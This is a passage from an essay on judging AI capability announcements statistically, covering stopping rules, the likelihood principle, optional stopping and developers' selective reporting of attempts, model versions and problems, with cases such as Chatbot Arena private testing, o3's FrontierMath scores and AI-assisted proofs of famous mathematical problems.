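If the developer planned to continue until the third failure, the list contains every run with nine or more successes before that failure. This happens whenever the first 11 puzzles include at most two failures:

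$$\frac{1+11+55}{2^{11}} = \frac{67}{2048} \approx 0.033.$$

The same 12 results are therefore significant under one plan but not under the other. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, use this example to argue that the plan shouldn't matter. Their argument relies on the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of an unknown quantity. Here the unknown quantity is the system's success rate, $\theta$, and the likelihood functions for the two plans are

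$$220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3 \quad\text{and}\quad 55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3.$$

The numbers 220 and 55 count the orders in which the successes and failures could have come. They don't depend on $\theta$, so they cancel when we compare two possible success rates. Under either plan, for example, the results are 4.4 times as probable at a success rate of 80% as at 50%.

According to the likelihood principle, the likelihood function contains all the information that an experiment provides about the unknown quantity, and proportional likelihood functions contain the same information. By this principle, the developer's 12 results are equally good evidence under both plans. P-values conflict with the principle because they also depend on results that never happened, such as 12 successes out of 12.

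### Judging a method by its long-run errors

Many statisticians reject this conclusion. They judge a method by how often it would mislead people who used it repeatedly, and they count the stopping rule as part of the method. The medical statistician Peter Armitage and the philosopher Deborah Mayo are prominent defenders of this view.

Suppose that a new model is no better than the old one. The developer compares them on equal batches of tasks, tests for a significant difference at the 5% level after each batch, and stops as soon as it finds one. The chance of a false finding grows with the number of looks:

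| Looks at the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false finding | 5% | 8% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% |

A researcher who keeps collecting data and testing it, with no limit on the number of tests, is certain to get a false finding eventually. *U-Phil blogging the likelihood principle new summary* (2012) describes two researchers who each end up with 169 observations and an average 1.96 standard errors from zero, just enough for significance. One planned on 169 observations, so the chance of a false finding was 5%. The other checked after every observation and stopped at the first significant result, which carried a 32% chance of a false finding in the first 50 checks alone. Under the likelihood principle, the two researchers have the same evidence.

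Researchers can check their data more than once and still keep the overall error rate at 5% if they set a stricter threshold. With two equally spaced checks, a result at either check must be at least 2.18 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96. Some methods remain valid under any stopping rule.

Berger and Wolpert find the stricter threshold peculiar. In one of their examples, a scientist has 100 observations whose average is 2.0 standard errors from zero. The result is significant if the scientist always meant to stop there. But if the scientist would have taken another 100 after a disappointing result, the threshold is 2.18 and the result isn't significant. The scientist takes the second 100, and the average is now 2.2 standard errors from zero. A statistician asks what the scientist would have done after another disappointing result. The scientist would have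 taken a third batch if a grant had come through, so the significance of the data now depends on a funding agency's decision.

Mayo (2025), in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)*, where QRPs are questionable research practices, replies that such examples misrepresent the long-run view. If a researcher planned 100 observations, took 100 and got a p-value of 0.02, that p-value stands even if the researcher admits that a bad result might have tempted them to secretly keep sampling. The admission is a good reason to audit the researcher's future work more strictly, but not to discount a result obtained fairly.

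This reply works well when the developer had planned when to stop. It is harder to apply to a developer that runs a system, wins and stops without having decided what it would do after a loss. The long-run error rate depends on what it would have done, and the developer may not know that any better than the reader does.

### Judging only by the data

The opposing view can seem wrong at first. Leonard Savage, who became one of its best-known advocates, first heard it from the statistician George Barnard in 1952 and thought it scandalous that a professional could propose something "so patently wrong". Ten years later, he could hardly believe that anyone resisted an idea "so patently right".

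Savage, Dennis Lindley and other Bayesians ignore the stopping rule because it cancels out of Bayes' theorem. Let $x$ be the full record of results, and let $s(x)$ be the probability that the developer, seeing those results arrive one by one, continues each time until the last and then stops. If the decision depends only on the results so far, $s(x)$ is the same whichever hypothesis is true:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid x)}{P(H_0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} \times \frac{P(x \mid H_1)\,s(x)}{P(x \mid H_0)\,s(x)}.$$

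*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains the intuition. A developer who waits for a significant result makes that kind of data more likely by the same factor under both hypotheses, so the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same.

People who don't accept Bayesian methods can also reach the likelihood principle. In 1962, Allan Birnbaum derived it from two ideas that many statisticians already accepted. One is that if a coin decides which of two laboratories analyses a sample, the laboratory that wasn't chosen has no bearing on the conclusion. The other is that a detail of the results adds no information about $\theta$ if its probability, given the rest of the results, is the same for every $\theta$.

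To apply Birnbaum's argument to the puzzles, suppose that a coin flip decides whether the developer stops after 12 puzzles or at the third failure, and the result is nine successes and three failures. The probability that the developer was following the 12-puzzle plan is $220/(220+55)$, or 80%, whatever the value of $\theta$, so learning which plan was used adds no information about $\theta$. By the laboratory idea, the coin flip doesn't matter either, so the evidence must be the same for two developers who had different plans from the start. Mayo disputes this proof, and Berger and Wolpert acknowledge that Birnbaum later came close to rejecting the principle.

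They also argue that adjusting for the stopping rule can make estimates worse. The unbiased estimate of the success rate is 75% under the 12-puzzle plan and 82% under the plan that ends at the third failure. If a coin flip picks the plan, and the record could have come from either, reporting the average of the two estimates gives a lower expected squared error than adjusting for the plan, whatever the true rate is. However, this argument relies on the coin flip, and real developers choose their stopping rules for reasons that may depend on what they know about the system.

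Even a Bayesian has to consider the stopping rule when choosing an experiment, because the rule affects what the experiment costs and how much it is likely to reveal. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) argues that the two camps are closer than they seem, since Bayesian principles can require Bayesians to consider stopping rules that don't affect the posterior probabilities.

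An obvious worry is that a developer could deceive Bayesians by testing until the evidence happens to look good. In 1963, D. Kerridge proved a limit on how often this can work. Suppose that hypothesis $T$ is true and $F$ is false, and that a reader gives them prior probabilities $\pi(T)$ and $\pi(F)$. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge’s law*, sets out the proof in a few steps. By Bayes' theorem, the reader's probability for $T$ can fall to $p$ or below only if the data are at least

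$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\pi(T)}{\pi(F)}$$

times as probable under $F$ as under $T$. Now add up the probabilities of all the records on which the developer would stop with the reader misled to this degree. Under $F$, they can't add up to more than 1. Under $T$, which is what actually generates the data, they can't add up to more than

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi(F)}{\pi(T)}.$$

Suppose a reader thinks the share of puzzles a system solves is equally likely to be 50% or 80%, and the truth is 50%. However long the developer tests, the chance that the reader ever becomes 95% sure of the wrong answer is at most 5.3%, and the chance of becoming 99% sure is at most about 1%. A developer who refuses to stop until the reader is that sure will probably test forever. If the developer instead tests until a p-value is significant, they are certain to get a significant result eventually.

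### When the prior is only a convention

Kerridge's limit protects a reader only if the prior gives the truth a reasonable probability. Armitage described a case in 1962 where it doesn't. Suppose two models are equally good, and a reader starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of the difference between them as equally plausible. The developer tests until the measured difference is two standard errors from zero. The reader's 95% interval will then always exclude zero, the true value. Kerridge's limit doesn't help because the uniform prior gives a difference of exactly zero no probability.

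Berger and Wolpert answer that a reader who considers zero a real possibility should give it some probability from the start. Suppose the reader gives zero a 50% chance and spreads the rest over a normal distribution with ten times the variance of a single observation. If 10,000 observations then average three standard errors from zero, the reader should still think there is a 78% chance that the true difference is zero, even though the p-value would be about 0.003.

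de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, extend the criticism to default priors, which researchers choose by convention or for convenience. They were responding to simulations by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. In one, Rouder generated 20,000 experiments under each of two hypotheses and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The odds kept their meaning. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1, for example, the favoured hypothesis had generated the data about 3.5 times as often as the other.

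De Heide and Grünwald reproduce this result but object that Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. In practice, the true effect is one particular value, and few researchers believe their default prior enough to bet on it. When de Heide and Grünwald fixed the true effect instead, the odds generally lost their meaning under optional stopping. They conclude that only a Bayesian whose prior represents their actual beliefs fairly well can fully ignore the stopping rule.

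Some default priors depend on the stopping rule. Harold Jeffreys's standard prior is proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$ if the developer planned 12 puzzles and to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1}$ if the developer planned to stop at the third failure. After nine successes and three failures, the posterior mean of the success rate is 73% under the first plan and 76% under the second. The difference is small here, but a reader who uses this convention isn't following the likelihood principle.

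These objections matter for AI announcements because readers seldom have a well-founded prior for a new system's success rate. They will often use a convenient one, such as the earlier assumption that eight hardware levels were equally likely. A conclusion that changes a lot under another reasonable prior doesn't deserve much confidence, whatever the stopping rule was.

### More spending makes a different trial

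So far, every try has had the same chance of success. A developer who adds hardware between tries changes that chance, so the tries aren't repeats of one trial. Berger and Wolpert warn that the likelihood principle applies to two experiments only if the unknown quantity is the same in both.

In the opening case, the system fails on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 machines and wins on 64. Counting this as one success in seven tries gives a rate of 14%, which may not be the system's success rate on any number of machines. Adding together Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov has the same problem, because the total of 5½ points out of 12 combines the results of two different machines.

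A reader can still use the whole record by comparing hypotheses about how success depends on hardware. Suppose the reader considers two. Under the "luck" hypothesis, hardware makes no difference and the system has a 5% chance of beating the champions on any run. Under the "threshold" hypothesis, the system always wins once it has enough machines, and the number it needs is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128.

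| Record | Probability under "luck" | Probability under "threshold" | Ratio in favour of "threshold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned run on 64 machines, which wins | 5% | 87.5% | 17.5 |
| Six failures on smaller numbers, then a win on 64 | 3.7% | 12.5% | 3.4 |

The six failures make the evidence for a threshold about five times weaker. Failures are common under the luck hypothesis, but the threshold hypothesis fits the longer record only if the system needs exactly 64 machines.

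A statistician who cares about long-run errors would also be less impressed by the longer record. A system that can win only by luck has a 5% chance of winning one planned run but a 30% chance of winning at least one of seven. The two camps calculate different things, but both need to know about the six failures. They would overrate the win if the developer announced only the run on 64 machines.

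### Stopping rules that carry information

Bayesians make an exception for informative stopping rules, which provide information about the unknown quantity beyond what is in the data. Berger and Wolpert give an example in which the success rate is either 49% or 51%. Results arrive about once a second if it is 49% and about once an hour if it is 51%. The experimenter stops at the first result that arrives after one minute. The experimenter will usually have about 60 results if the rate is 49% and only one if it is 51%, so the number of results is much better evidence of the success rate than the successes and failures are.

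They solve this by counting the arrival times as part of the data. The time, tokens and money that an AI system uses on each try should count as data for the same reason. If a developer tests until a token budget runs out, the number of tries depends on how many tokens each one takes, which may differ between a strong system and a weak one.

Private tests are harder to deal with, because readers can't add them to the data. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) describes a decision-maker, Karen, who relies on data that Beth collected. If Karen suspects that Beth chose the stopping rule after seeing the results of a pilot experiment, the rule gives Karen some information about those results.

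The effect can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Suppose a system is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success on each try, or weak, with a 30% chance. The developer makes one try in private. If it succeeds, the developer announces a public demonstration with a single try. If it fails, the developer announces one with up to five tries. The reader knows this procedure but not the private result. The first public try then succeeds.

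| What the reader takes into account | Probability if strong | Probability if weak | Chance that the system is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public success alone | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| The success and the plan for a single try | 81% | 9% | 90% |
| The success and the plan for up to five tries | 9% | 21% | 30% |

The plan matters here only because it reveals the private result. If the developer published that result too, the plan would add no information. Berger and Wolpert think informative stopping rules are rare when the data include all the relevant observations. AI announcements often leave some out, since a developer can test a system many times in private before a public attempt.

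IBM's refusal of a third match may have carried information of this kind, because its engineers knew Deep Blue's weaknesses better than anyone outside the company. But the refusal is weak evidence. A company that has already beaten the world champion gains little from a rematch and would be embarrassed by a loss, so IBM might well have refused even if it expected to win. The 12 games are public, including the 1996 defeat, so readers can weigh them whatever they think of IBM's reasons for stopping. The bigger loss from stopping is the evidence that more games would have provided. IBM announced in September 1997 that its RS/6000 SP supercomputer was now 58% faster, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on September 2nd*, but Kasparov never played a faster Deep Blue.

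### Three developers with the same win

Suppose three developers each beat the same target on their first try, with the same hardware. Developer A planned a single try and would have published the result either way. Developer B planned to keep trying until its system beat the target, and to publish every try. Developer C made one try and would have hidden a failure. A reader wants to know whether each system's chance of success per try is 50% or 5%.

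If the reader knows that each developer made exactly one try, each of the three wins favours a 50% success rate over a 5% rate by 10 to 1. B's plan to continue doesn't change the probability of winning on the first try. For someone who cares about long-run errors, a first-try win is as strong evidence for B's system as for A's, because a system with a 5% success rate would win on the first try only 5% of the time. They would learn nothing from the claim that B's system eventually won, because B would have continued until it did. B's plan still biases the estimated success rate upwards, as explained earlier.

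Mayo's reply to Berger and Wolpert applies to C. C's willingness to hide a failure is a good reason to check its other announcements, but it doesn't change the chance that this one try would succeed. C's win counts as much as A's if the reader can be sure there were no earlier tries.

Readers usually can't be sure whether a developer made other attempts and left them out of its announcement. The next table shows how much evidence an announcement provides when this is possible.

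| What the developer does | Chance of the announcement at a 50% rate | Chance at a 5% rate | Ratio in favour of the 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one try and publishes either result | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Tries until it wins, and reports a win on the first try | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Makes up to 20 tries and publishes only a win | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 |
| Tries until it wins, and reports only that it won | 100% | 100% | 1 |

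*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* claims that an experimenter can't fool a Bayesian by keeping optional stopping secret. That is true when the experimenter hides only the rule and publishes all the data, but not in the last two rows, where the developer hides the failures. If B had won on the tenth try and published all ten, the record would have favoured the 5% rate by about 32 to 1. A reader who heard only about the win, and assumed it came from a single planned try, would have favoured the 50% rate by 10 to 1.

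## Selective reporting of attempts, versions and problems

A developer can make a lucky win look like strong evidence by hiding its failed tries, and it can leave out other results too. The developer in the opening case might have built several versions of its system, run each at several effort levels, and tried other contests before this one. If it announced only the best result, the announcement would be true, but readers wouldn't know how many results the developer had to choose from.

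Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of how they turned out. A developer can select in four ways:

| Selection among | What the developer publishes | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The run that worked | How many runs there were |
| Versions | The variant of the model that scored best | How many variants the developer tested |
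| Settings | The best combination of effort level, scaffold and scoring rule | The scores at the other settings |
| Problems | The problems the system solved | Which problems the developer tried |

A developer can make a system look more reliable than it is by choosing which attempts to report, and more broadly capable by choosing which problems to report. Choosing among versions or settings raises the reported score. These choices multiply, so a developer with four versions, six effort levels and five runs of each combination has 120 results to pick from.

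### The best of 27 equally good versions

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model that are all equally good. The tests are noisy, so the scores differ anyway. Measure how far each score is from the true level in standard errors, and assume that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The highest score is below $z$ only if all 27 scores are, which has probability $\Phi(z)^{27}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single score is below $z$. This equals one half when $z$ is about 1.95. The average of the highest score is

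$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 27\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{26}\,dz \approx 2.00,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. So the best of 27 equally good versions scores about two standard errors above their true level, on average. It passes the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors about half the time.

| Versions tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.51 |

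The first few versions add the most. Going from one version to ten adds three times as much as going from 27 to 100.

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's operators turn the votes into ratings on a scale like the Elo scale used for AlphaGo. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the operators let some developers test several unnamed versions in private and publish only the one they preferred. The paper identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic labs.

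Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck alone could affect its score. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. Two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. The highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high, which would wrongly imply that it wins 53% of votes against an equally good model.

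The paper also simulates the benefit of private testing, but its figures conflict. In one place the gain is about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another it is about 50 points from testing 20. With a standard error of 11, luck alone would produce a gain of only about 16 points with ten versions and 20 points with 20. The larger gains in the paper require much noisier scores or real differences between the versions.

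The reply from LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, centred on real differences between models. It said that it had published its policy on private testing, that any developer could submit as many versions as they liked, and that the leaderboard listed only models the public could use. It also objected to treating the choice of a better model as a bias. It compared this to the basketball player Stephen Curry's three-point record, which is above the league average because he is a better shooter.

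The objection is right to the extent that the versions differ in quality. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of a score and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the versions' true levels. If both follow normal distributions, the best score of 27 is about $2\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$ above the average version, and the share of that lead that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are both 11 points, the best version appears to be 31 points better than average, with half of that due to quality and half to luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is probably too large to be luck alone.

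The half due to luck would disappear if the operators rated the chosen version again using only new votes. The other half would remain, but it might reflect Arena voters' tastes more than other users' needs. In April 2025, an experimental chat version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the site. The version people could download ranked 32nd after LMArena added it. New votes for the experimental version wouldn't have revealed this problem, because people received a different model.

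Several of the paper's authors disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. This gives them an interest in the outcome, but the validity of their argument about reporting the best of many versions doesn't depend on their affiliation.

### Two scores for o3 on FrontierMath

A gap between two published scores can come from several kinds of selection at once. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the newly released o3 and measured about 10%.

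Epoch AI suggested that the difference may have come from OpenAI using a stronger scaffold, more inference compute or a different set of problems. OpenAI probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. Another possible cause is that the models differed. OpenAI said that it had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use, and ARC Prize reported that the released model was different from the preview it had tested in December.

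Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of about 15 percentage points between the two scores. With 180 and 290 problems, the standard error of the difference is under four points.

The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap either. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the larger set of 290 contained all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new problems would still score 15.5%. So the new problems could account for at most about two-thirds of the gap, and the rest would have to come from the model, the scaffold, the spending or luck.

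OpenAI disclosed its use of extra computing when it announced the score, mentioning "aggressive test-time compute settings". TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The headline encouraged readers to remember only the 25%, the higher of the two published figures. Measuring how much each cause contributed would require rerunning the December version with ordinary compute settings, but OpenAI never released that version.

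### Mathematical results and missing denominators

Selective reporting can mislead readers about how capable a system is, even when every reported proof is valid. To judge capability, they need to know the total number of attempts made, problems tried or dollars spent to get the reported successes.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than $n$, as $n^{1+o(1)}$, where the $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for infinitely many $n$, where $\delta$ is fixed and greater than zero. Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

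After verifying the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again to measure their success rate at different amounts of inference compute. Because these runs came after the original search, the resulting curve avoids the bias of stopping at the first success.

But the curve covers only one problem, which OpenAI chose because a model had already solved it. The model found the solution during a test on a collection of Erdős problems, and OpenAI doesn't say how many problems the collection contained or how many the model failed to solve. The same curve could come from a model that solved one problem in five or one in 500.

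*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows how different a result looks when its failures are included. Feng and colleagues ran an AI system on 700 problems that a public database of Erdős problems listed as open. An automated check narrowed the output to about 200 candidate solutions, which human experts graded. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed, and another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended. The remaining 13 settled the problem as intended, but for eight of them the solution was already in the literature.

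That leaves five apparently new solutions from 700 problems, or 0.7%. Announcing that an AI had solved five open Erdős problems would have been just as true and sounded much more impressive. Feng and colleagues instead concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

OpenAI's next large announcement, in August 2026, was that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each of which had seen no progress on its main result for at least ten years. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems had cost as much without being solved. *OpenAI, updated*, a post on the mathematics blog Persiflage (2026), repeats a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500.

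If the rumour is true and the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole effort cost up to $1 million, or $100,000 per solution. Even then, the success rate might not be 2%. A commenter on the blog had heard that OpenAI held many unpublished results, and if so, the number of successes is also unknown.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that, according to these equations, a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. It also published a version for the proof checker Lean. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, six of which were still open at the time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem.

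OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for the effort. After hearing a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Lean formalisation took another 17 hours.

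| | Messages between agents | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All attempted problems | 4.9 million | About 300 billion |
| Navier–Stokes | 2.7 million | About 130 billion |

Willison (2026) estimates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The internal model may have cost a different amount to run, but the estimate fits Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, which reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

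These figures give an upper bound on what the whole system needed, including its human help. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, combined the groups' most useful ideas, and switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. They also gave the agents a solution to a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. If all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they used about 176 times as many agent-hours as the related problem took. OpenAI doesn't say whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

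The results on the other problems, which used about 170 billion tokens, are missing, so readers can't calculate the system's success rate. If a system had an independent 10% chance of solving each of six open problems, it would solve at least one 47% of the time. A reader who heard about one success would therefore overrate the system if they assumed it had tried only that problem. Still, there were only six Millennium problems to choose from, which allows much less selection than an unknown list of Erdős problems. OpenAI had also started training this model only on 28 August, so there was little time for earlier failures.

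Counting the other five problems as failures would be unfair. After the related problem was solved, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes because it looked the most promising. The results for the unsolved problems are therefore censored. We know that the agents hadn't found a solution by the time they were moved, but not whether they would have found one with another 130 billion tokens.

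#### The October release

A month later, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, and this time it said how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the total as about 4,000, so about 9% of the problems led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried.

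The typical result was cheap to produce. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave most of the problems to one agent with one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

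That average covers only the published results, so readers still need to know how many hours the failures used. If each of the 4,000 problems used three hours, OpenAI used 12,000 hours in total, or 32 for each published result and 51 for each full solution. The failures could have used more hours than the successes if the agents kept going until they reached a limit, or fewer if they stopped early.

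An average can also hide results that took much longer. The most celebrated result in the release was a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI said this result didn't come from its standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours.

Knowing the denominator doesn't make two success rates comparable. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The drop doesn't show that the system became worse, because a developer can raise the rate by choosing easier problems and lower it by choosing harder ones. Feng and colleagues partly avoided this by taking their problems from a database maintained by someone else.

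#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of it and of a more general version, which he found by working with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) adds that he used internal Claude models.

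Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has disclosed how much computing the proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) criticises this omission. The blogger had spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions for a much smaller mathematical project and guessed that the Riemann proof took at least 1,000 times as much computing. That would cost at least $1.3 million at the same prices, but one person's experience with a different problem is weak evidence.

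The length of the proof doesn't show how much computing it took. If Claude wrote each of the 17 million lines once, at about ten tokens a line, the final text took 170 million output tokens, which would cost less than $10,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price. The failed drafts and abandoned ideas, which don't appear in the published files, could have taken a thousand times as many tokens.

Besides the successful attempt, one failed attempt is public. In August, Anthropic published the result of an earlier attempt in which Claude couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic presented this as a new theorem, which it was, but a count of attempts to prove the hypothesis should include it as a failure. Nobody outside the company knows how many other attempts produced nothing worth publishing.

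Selection among problems is less of a concern here than in the other cases. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on this point. People could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI solved earlier just happened to be easy for it, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a test. Because others had chosen it decades earlier, a developer couldn't have picked it after the fact, but could still hide how many attempts and how much money the proof took.

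### What silence about spending reveals

When a developer announces a success without disclosing what it spent on hardware, readers may suspect that the figure was embarrassing. Economists call a precise version of this argument unravelling. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both set it out in 1981. They consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it or stay silent, but can't lie.

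Suppose eight developers beat the same target, using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 machines. Each can prove how many it used, and each wants readers to think the number was small. If all eight stay silent, readers will assume each used about 32, the average. The five developers that used 16 or fewer therefore have a reason to publish. Once they do, the average for the remaining three is about 75, so the developers that used 32 and 64 publish too. Only the developer that used 128 is still silent, and readers can infer its number from that silence.

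This reasoning assumes that readers are suspicious enough. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), participants acting as readers didn't assume the worst often enough, and those acting as senders profited by hiding bad results. Several of the argument's other premises also don't hold for AI announcements.

One assumption is that readers know the information exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that firms can withhold bad news when readers can't tell whether they have anything to disclose. Suppose that half of the developers in the example can't produce a reliable figure, perhaps because their runs shared a cluster with other work, and that readers can't tell which half. Developers with figures of 32 or less publish them, and those with 64 or 128 stay silent. Readers estimate that a silent developer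 used about 45 machines, so the developer in the opening case, which used 64, looks better if it doesn't publish. The same applies to score curves, since readers can't tell whether a developer tested its system at lower spending and withheld the results or never ran the tests.

Disclosing costs may also help rivals. A competitor could learn from an exact bill, broken down by method, which approach works and how much to budget for it. A rumour of success was enough to make OpenAI start its Navier–Stokes effort, and one that included the cost would have been more useful. A developer with an impressively small bill may therefore keep it secret, in which case readers who assume the bill was large will be wrong.

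Readers and developers must also agree on which news is bad. A customer may prefer a result that cost little, but an investor may be impressed that a company can put 10,000 agents on one problem within days. OpenAI's executives told reporters that they had devoted enormous computing power to Navier–Stokes, which suggests that the expense didn't embarrass them. If some developers want to look frugal and others want to look powerful, the process of elimination never starts.

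The silence about the cost of the Riemann proof is weak evidence of high spending. The bill may have been large, or it may have been small and Anthropic wants to hide that from competitors, or the mathematician may have cared more about the theorem than the cost. The size of the proof and the short time it took are better evidence of a large bill. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks.

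### When selected results can still inform

A developer can publish the log of a run to prove that the run took place, but even if it wants to disclose everything, no log can prove that it made no other attempts in private. Readers therefore can't distinguish an honest developer that succeeded on its only try from one that hid 19 failures.

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results: The Cost of Proving Your Honesty*, studies a researcher who pays for experiments and can hide the bad results, while readers can't see how many experiments were run. Readers who understand the researcher's incentives can work out how many experiments such a researcher would run, and they treat any missing result as a failure. The researcher therefore gains nothing by hiding results and publishes them all. But if readers expect ten runs and a developer makes only one, which succeeds, they will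 assume it hid nine failures. To be believed, the developer has to pay for all ten. Henry shows that researchers in this position run more experiments than they would if readers could see the number.

The model depends on readers knowing the costs and stakes well enough to guess how many experiments were run. Readers of AI announcements usually don't know them that well. Before the rumour about the August results, an outsider could have believed that OpenAI had tried 20 problems or 2,000.

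If readers know how many results a reported result was selected from, it can tell them more than a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a large sample with the same number of results drawn at random. With normally distributed errors, the highest results are more informative, because the best of many scores varies less than a single score. The best score among 27 equally good versions is two standard errors too high on average, but its standard deviation is only about half a standard error. A reader who knows there were 27 versions can subtract the two standard errors and get an estimate as precise as the average of four random scores.

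That precision disappears if the reader doesn't know the number. Suppose the score is equally likely to be the only one or the best of 27. The reader's best correction is to subtract one standard error, which leaves a typical error of about 1.3 standard errors. That is worse than for a score the reader knows is the only one. Even when the reader knows the number, selection can be harmful if the errors have a heavy upper tail, because the highest score is then often a freak result.

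The same contrast appears when each try either succeeds or fails. Suppose a developer makes either one try or 20 and reports only whether any of them worked. The reader knows how many tries the developer made and has to decide between two equally likely success rates.

| Possible success rates per try | Chance of deciding correctly after one try | Chance after hearing whether any of 20 tries worked |
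|---|---|---|
| 50% or 5% | 73% | 68% |
| 5% or 0.1% | 52% | 81% |

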